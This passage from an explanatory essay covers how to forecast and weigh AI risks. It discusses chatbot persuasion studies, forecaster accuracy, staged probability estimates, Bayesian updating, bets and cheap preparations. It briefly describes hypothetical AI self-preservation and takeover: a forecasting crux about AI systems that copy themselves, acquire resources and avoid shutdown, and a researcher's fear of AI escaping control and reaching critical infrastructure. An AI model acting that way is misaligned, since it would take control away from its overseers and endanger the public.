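Newer research on conversations with AI is less reassuring. A fake video shows everyone the same thing, and people who distrust the source can ignore it, but a chatbot can answer each person's objections for as long as they keep talking. In an experiment before the 2024 American election, Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) had people discuss the candidates with a chatbot. When it argued for Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect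 of a campaign advertisement. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Participants in these experiments had agreed to take part, but a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot. Suppose a conversation persuades 3% of those who have one to switch sides. If 2% of voters have one, 0.06% switch, and the winner's margin changes by 0.12 percentage points. If half of all voters regularly discuss politics with chatbots that lean the same way, 1.5% switch, and the margin changes by three points, which would decide many elections. The calm of 2024 is good evidence about fake videos at that time, but much weaker evidence about 2028, because few people in 2024 asked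 a chatbot how to vote.

### Are the errors really opposite?

The evidence that expert panels underestimate AI's abilities is fairly strong, because it comes from several surveys with hundreds of questions and answers on record. The evidence that people overestimate AI's social effects is weaker, because it relies on Amodei's warning, the 47% estimate and the fear of deepfakes. These became famous because they were alarming, so they are a poor sample of what people expected. The typical economist in 2025 expected hardly any change in unemployment by 2030, and nobody can grade that forecast yet.

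A forecast can also look wrong because the effect it predicted is late. If companies take five years to adopt a new ability, a forecaster who allows two will look wrong for three years and then be proved right. Some effects, such as AI companies' revenue and the harms of AI companions, were larger than nearly everyone expected.

The record of earlier forecasts justifies some extra doubt about predictions of upheaval within a year or two of a new AI ability, but it doesn't justify discounting every forecast of harm by a fixed amount.

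### Why a good record says little about catastrophes

Researchers usually measure a forecaster's accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the result, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better. The experts in the tournament gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. It did, so they score

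Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95.

Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25. If AI had fallen short, both groups would have scored below 0.01. Researchers can therefore learn very little from one question, so they average the score over many.

Across all 38 questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two trivial rules, predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule.

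Simple rules do well because most dramatic events don't happen in any given year. James Newport, director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, lists among its successes for 2025 correctly expecting no major war between India and Pakistan, no devastating bird flu pandemic and no lasting oil shock (Newport, 2026). Someone who always answers "no" would have got all three right. His article gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell whether the centre was more accurate than this rule. Newport also claims that the centre spotted the growing risk of American involvement in Venezuela weeks before most newspapers, which is better evidence of skill because it meant anticipating something unusual.

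The problem gets worse with rare events. Suppose Clara gives an AI disaster by 2030 a 1% chance and David gives it 20%. If it doesn't happen, Clara scores 0.0001 and David 0.04. Even if David's 20% is exactly right, Clara will get the better score four times out of five. With twenty independent questions, each with a true chance of 20%, at least one event would almost certainly happen and count against her forecasts, but the 2030 forecast can be scored only once.

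The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, so accuracy on the short-range questions doesn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust. The next large batch of questions will have answers in 2030, which is too late to help with forecasts for that year.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

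A forecast of harm can fail because people believed it and acted to prevent the harm. The year 2000 computer problem is the usual example. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banks, power grids and aircraft might fail at midnight. Governments and companies spent several hundred billion dollars on repairs, by common estimates, and very little went wrong. The Pentagon lost the use of some spy satellites for a few days. In Sheffield, a hospital program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 received wrong results from Down's syndrome screening.

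Many programmers think the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster. Sceptics such as the economist John Quiggin reply that Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less and had hardly any more trouble. Defenders answer that those countries depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that international suppliers had already made. Both sides are probably partly right, because large banks had faults that would have corrupted their accounts, while many smaller organisations could have waited and fixed whatever broke. The lack of serious failures on 1 January 2000 doesn't settle the argument, because both sides expected it once the repairs were done.

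Anyone whose warning fails can make this excuse, so it needs evidence that somebody acted and that the action was large enough to matter. Amodei told Axios that he wanted to push governments and companies to prepare. But the United States has not introduced the tax on AI use that he proposed, so his warning doesn't explain today's low unemployment. The effect of warnings about deepfakes is less clear. In February 2024 American regulators banned AI-generated voices in unsolicited automated calls, and 20 technology companies promised to act against deceptive election content. These steps may have stopped some fakes, although forgers still had plenty of other tools.

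Forecasters can avoid being proved wrong by a response to their warning if they give separate probabilities for what happens if people act and if they don't. The AI Futures Project now states that its dates assume development as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause would not prove them wrong. The drawback is that only one of the two scenarios can happen, so the forecast for the other can't be tested. Forecasters can sometimes solve this by making predictions about people who ignore the warning. For example, one could predict that by the end of 2028 cyberattacks will have shut down 10% of the hospitals that take more than a month to install security updates, but only 2% of those that take less than a week. Even if most hospitals heed the warning, the prediction can be checked against what happens to the slow ones.

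## How to weigh a catastrophic claim against a modest one

On Thanksgiving, 26 November 2026, Nikola Jurkovic of METR published an open letter to his family. He wrote that humanity has about a 50% chance of being "destroyed or disempowered" before the end of 2030 unless companies deliberately and substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI (Faisal, 2026, *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*). Two months earlier, Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said there was a "0% chance" that 2030 would be the end of the world (CBS News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*).

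Other public estimates lie between these two. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Financial Express. If the risk were spread evenly, 10% over ten years would be about 4% over four years. Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier, and reports that most people who fear such outcomes still expect them in a few years, not a few months.

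Huang's company, Nvidia, sells the chips that AI runs on and has a market value of $5.3 trillion. When asked why anyone should trust him, he replied that Nvidia's success depends on safe products. Jurkovic has spent his working life among people who worry about dangerous AI. Huang's financial interest and Jurkovic's background are both reasons for caution, but neither shows how likely a catastrophe is.

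### What a claim about extinction implies for smaller disasters

Jurkovic and Hubinger are forecasting something much worse than destabilisation. Any event that kills a tenth of humanity also kills a million people, so nobody can consistently give level 4 a higher probability than level 3. If half of Jurkovic's 50% is for destruction, he must give levels 3 and 4 at least 25% each. The other half is harder to place, because an AI system might take control while shops and power supplies keep running. That would be a terrible loss, but it would not meet any threshold on the four-level scale.

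His estimate also has a condition. If a deliberate slowdown has a 40% chance of happening and would cut the risk to 10% (both numbers are invented), the overall risk is

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%.

We can't infer anything about the lower levels from Huang's zero. Someone can be certain that the world will survive 2030 and still expect the worst slump since the 1930s. The most quoted disagreement about AI therefore helps little in judging whether AI will destabilise societies.

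A less famous forecast in the same letter is more useful. Jurkovic gives a 5% to 20% chance that people won't be able to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027 because AI has either taken over or badly disrupted their way of life. Readers can check this forecast in a year, and disrupted holidays are much easier to observe than disempowerment. According to Webdunia's *‘2027 में कोविड से भी बड़ा संकट ला सकता है AI’* (2026), a report in Hindi, he fears an AI system that gets out of control and reaches critical infrastructure, someone using AI to make a biological weapon, and leaders carelessly handing their power to AI. He accepts that the harm so far has been mainly economic.

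### One route, two forecasters

Comparing a claim of catastrophe with a claim of modest disruption is easier if both sides build their estimates in the same way:

1. Fix the event, the deadline and what counts as caused by AI.
2. Start from the base rate.
3. Split the claim into stages, and estimate each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened.
4. Update the estimates when new evidence arrives.
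5. Repeat this for every separate route to the event, then combine the routes.

For job loss, the event to forecast is that US unemployment stays above 10% for about a year before the end of 2030, and would not have done so without AI. Judging by American history, the chance of such a spell in four years, from any cause, is 4% to 8%. A forecaster who thinks AI is nothing special should therefore put the chance of an AI-caused spell well below that.

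The route has three stages. AI progress has to be rapid. Employers then have to replace workers on a large scale within the time left. Finally, unemployment has to stay high even though some people find new work and the government tries to help. Suppose Emma is sceptical and Felix is alarmed:

Emma: 0.14 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.84%

Felix: 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%.

Emma's 0.14 is the average probability that economists gave to rapid progress by 2030. Felix's 0.6 resembles a newer estimate from the AI Futures Project, which puts the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65% (The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026)). The other four numbers are illustrations, and no survey supports them.

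None of Felix's inputs looks extreme. He thinks rapid progress is somewhat more likely than not and treats the rest as a toss-up, yet his answer is 18 times Emma's. To see where the gap comes from, let Emma accept one of his numbers at a time:

| Emma accepts Felix's figure for | Change | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid progress | 0.14 to 0.6 | 3.6% |
| Large-scale replacement of workers | 0.2 to 0.5 | 2.1% |
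| Lasting unemployment | 0.3 to 0.5 | 1.4% |

Emma and Felix disagree most about the pace of AI, but even if Emma fully accepted Felix's view of progress, his estimate would still be four times hers, because they also disagree about employers and governments. Among the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues, nearly all the disagreement was about questions like these rather than the pace of AI. Emma and Felix differ more about progress than those economists did, and the same is probably true of most sceptics and people who expect disaster when they argue in public.

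Each number has to be the probability of that stage if the earlier stages have already happened. If Emma chose 0.2 partly because she doubts that AI will improve quickly, she has counted that doubt twice.

### How far should new evidence move an estimate?

The most influential new evidence of late 2026 is a METR report of 5 November. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by how much. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic redacted the most important data, so outsiders can't check the calculation.

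Emma can update with Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. She multiplies her old odds by how much more likely the evidence is if her hypothesis is true than if it is false. Her 14% for rapid progress is odds of 0.14/0.86, or 0.163. If she thinks such a report is three times as likely in a world heading for rapid progress as in any other, her new odds are

0.163 × 3 = 0.49,

which is a probability of 33%. Her estimate for the whole route rises from 0.84% to about 2%. If the redactions make her trust the report less and she uses a factor of 1.5, rapid progress rises only to 20% and the route to 1.2%. In both cases she has good reason to change her mind about AI research and is still a long way from expecting mass unemployment, because the report contains no information about employers.

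Felix should also update on US unemployment, which was 4% in November 2026. Suppose a job crisis arriving by 2030 had a one-in-four chance of already showing in the statistics, and that the statistics would certainly look normal if no crisis were coming. Normal statistics are then three-quarters as likely if a crisis is coming as if none is, so his estimate falls from 15% to about 12%. If he put the chance of early signs at nine in ten, the same statistics would cut his estimate to under 2%. He should decide which assumption he believes before he looks at the figures, since otherwise he can always explain away a month with no signs of a crisis.

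People easily count one piece of evidence several times. The AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward by five months in November and named METR's report as its biggest new reason, according to The Business Times. Jurkovic works at METR, as does Ajeya Cotra, who warned the same month about an extremely fast feedback loop in AI research. Cotra and Christiano are married. These ties don't make them wrong, but a reader who raises their estimate of the risk after the report, and again after each warning from people who have read it, is treating a small group of connected people as independent sources.

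Taken literally, Huang's estimate of 0% could never change in response to evidence, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by. He presumably meant that the probability is too small to worry about, which could be one in a thousand or one in a million.

### Adding the routes together

Job loss is only one way to reach a national crisis. If Felix also gives 15% to a failure of infrastructure and 15% to political breakdown, and the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

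1 − 0.85³ = 39%.

They are unlikely to be independent. Felix built his 15% from a 60% chance of rapid progress and a 25% chance of crisis if it happens. If the same is true of the other two routes, then all three depend on the same 60%, and the chance of at least one is

0.6 × (1 − 0.75³) = 35%.

That is only slightly lower. The figure would fall further, towards 15%, if the three crises also tended to happen together for other reasons, such as one incompetent government mishandling all of them. If each crisis ruled out the others, the figure would be 45%.

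Correlation therefore lowers the chance of at least one crisis but raises the chance of the combination of shocks that Barak and Bales fear. The chance of all three shocks is 0.3% (0.15³) if the routes are independent and 0.9% (0.6 × 0.25³) if they share a cause.

### Two ways to get the answer you want

A forecaster can push an estimate down by adding stages. In August 2015 the American statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. With a 50% chance at each, his chance of the nomination came to about 2%. Trump won it the following year. Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but this estimate had a flaw that is common in staged forecasts. A candidate who has survived five stages has proved much stronger than people thought, so his chance at the sixth should be far above 50%.

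The same thing can happen with AI. If AI has become good enough to replace millions of workers, and employers have replaced them, then several comforting assumptions were wrong, and the chance that governments also fail to cope may be higher than it looks from 2026. People also dislike giving probabilities close to 100%. If Emma splits one near-certain step into five smaller ones and gives each 90%, she cuts her overall estimate by about 41% without having learned anything new.

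Splitting a forecast into stages can also leave out other paths to the same event. Emma's calculation assumes that job loss causes a crisis only if progress is rapid. If she thinks job loss has even a 0.5% chance of causing one when progress is slower, she should add 0.86 × 0.5%, or 0.43 percentage points, which raises her estimate by half.

Staged estimates can be unstable. The best-known one about AI is from 2021, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied six probabilities to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 and got about 5%. A year later he raised it to more than 10%.

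An estimate of the risk of catastrophe tends to rise as the forecaster lists more ways it could happen. Someone who lists 20 ways AI could wreck a country and gives each a 2% chance arrives at a total of 33% if they are independent. Few people would put only 0.1% on a danger they have just described, so the total grows with the length of the list. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found this effect in 1994, when they asked people how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%, but when they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the answers added up to 73%. The true figure was above 90%, so the longer list gave the better answer in this case. Listing more dangers can inflate an estimate, but it can also correct for dangers people would otherwise overlook.

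The best protection is to estimate the same event in more than one way. Felix's 15% for AI-driven job loss is two to four times the historical chance of long mass unemployment from all causes combined. He could still be right, but he should be able to say at which stage AI differs from every earlier shock. Emma's 0.84% means odds of 118 to 1 against the whole event, and she should ask herself whether she would accept those odds. If that feels far too confident, her estimate for one of the stages is probably too low.

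### Why arguments rarely close the gap

In a study published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical to try to find out which group was mistaken. Over about eight weeks, the participants read one another's arguments and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. Their estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 changed little, from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and from 0.10% to 0.12% in the sceptical group.

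The researchers were particularly interested in cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants' own estimates implied that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Most of the disagreement seems to have come from deeper assumptions, such as how much weight to give base rates and how well societies respond to early harm.

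The two groups gave much closer estimates when asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. The sceptics put the probability at about 30% and the concerned group at about 40%. Many of the sceptics therefore thought that AI could end badly, but later or less completely than the concerned group expected. The difference in timing matters most for a forecast that ends in 2030.

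A newer study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), reached a similar conclusion without bringing people together. The researchers used language models to break down arguments made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted each premise into one of five types: a current fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value. They then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments on the same topic. On extinction and on jobs, opponents mostly disagreed about forecasts and cause and effect, and rarely about current facts.

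The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about what today's systems can do, and both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They differ on whether displaced workers will find new work without government help, which evidence could settle. They also differ on whether a change that benefits people on average justifies the disruption, which is a question of values.

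Opposing conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of pairs about extinction but in only 37% of pairs about jobs. A guest who predicts painful lay-offs and another who predicts higher living standards may both be right. Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left about a third of their causal claims unstated, compared with 5% of their forecasts. That is a good reason to write out the stages. In "AI will soon do most office work, so unemployment will soar", the word "so" stands in for two of Emma and Felix's three stages.

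The guests on one podcast are not a fair sample of experts, and the researchers relied on language models to fill in the unstated premises, though two people checked the arguments extracted for 30 of the speakers. But Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe something similar in a RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*: people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it is.

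### Settling it with money

When arguments fail, a bet at least forces both sides to agree on what would count as being right. Emma and Felix could easily agree on terms for the job-loss route. Suppose Emma pays Felix $94 if the crisis happens, and he pays her $6 if it doesn't. By his own estimate Felix gains $9 on average:

0.15 × $94 − 0.85 × $6 = $9.

Emma expects to gain about $5 by her own estimate. Both should want the bet, and if either refuses, they may not firmly believe their number.

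Extinction is harder to bet on because nobody would be left to collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, solved this by having Caplan pay Yudkowsky $100 up front. If AI has not wiped out humanity by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation.

For Yudkowsky, the bet is the same as a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which he might have accepted even if he thought the world was safe. The bet therefore reveals less about his beliefs than it seems to. Caplan's likely victory won't show that the risk was small either, because he can only observe the outcome in which he wins.

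An AI company's share price has the same weakness and can't show how likely extinction is. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, investors pushed them 17% above the offer price. The Business Times points out that investors will enjoy their gains if the fears are overblown and will have nothing to regret if the fears are right. If AI kills everyone, shares in a supermarket will be worthless too, so fear of extinction gives an investor no reason to prefer them.

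A national crisis is different, because money and courts would probably survive it. The loser might still be unable to pay if he had just lost his job or the banks had closed, so both bettors should give their stakes to a third party at the start. Bettors may want a payout most when times are bad. Felix might take his side of the bet as insurance for his job, even if he privately thought the risk was only 5%.

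A bet settles only what its terms cover. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine from overpopulation, bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years. Their prices fell after adjusting for inflation, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. The bet was about metals, so it didn't settle whether overpopulation would cause famine, though people still cite it as proof that the pessimists were wrong about population. Simon was right about a great deal, but he was also lucky with the dates. Researchers later found that Ehrlich would have won in more than half of the ten-year periods since 1900.

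### Preparing for something that probably won't happen

Emma and Felix may never agree on a probability, but they can still agree on what to do. Suppose an AI-driven attack on the power grid would cost $2 trillion, close to the midpoint of Stix and colleagues' estimate for a three-month shortage. A stock of spare transformers would cost $1 billion and halve the damage. It is worth buying if

probability × $1 trillion > $1 billion,

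which means any probability above 0.1%. If Emma puts the chance at 1% and Felix at 15%, both should buy the transformers, and they need not spend another evening arguing about it first. Suppose instead that the only way to halve the damage were a complete rebuilding of the grid for $100 billion. The threshold would then be 10%, and their disagreement would matter a lot.

Sarma and colleagues note that governments prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing on how likely it is, and recommend the same approach to advanced AI. For expensive measures, they suggest deciding in advance what evidence would trigger a reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or automating more than half of AI research. Emma doesn't expect either to happen, so she could accept an expensive programme that starts only if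 one does.

A probability alone is never enough to justify a particular measure. As Sarma and colleagues point out, an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. Felix could be right about the danger and still support a useless remedy, or one that makes another danger worse, as secrecy about AI models does in Barak's story. The calculation is also unreliable for very small probabilities, because nobody can tell one in a billion from one in a million, and a big enough imaginary loss can justify any expense even at one in a billion.

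Cheap measures that help against many dangers avoid most of these problems. According to Webdunia, Jurkovic advises his family to keep about two weeks of food and water at home, and some cash in case online banking fails. Someone who considers his coin toss absurd can still follow that advice, because the supplies are also useful after a hurricane and the family can eat the food later. The spare transformers would also help after a storm. At that price, government officials should buy them even if they think the chance of an attack is one in 500, so buying them doesn't mean they expect one.
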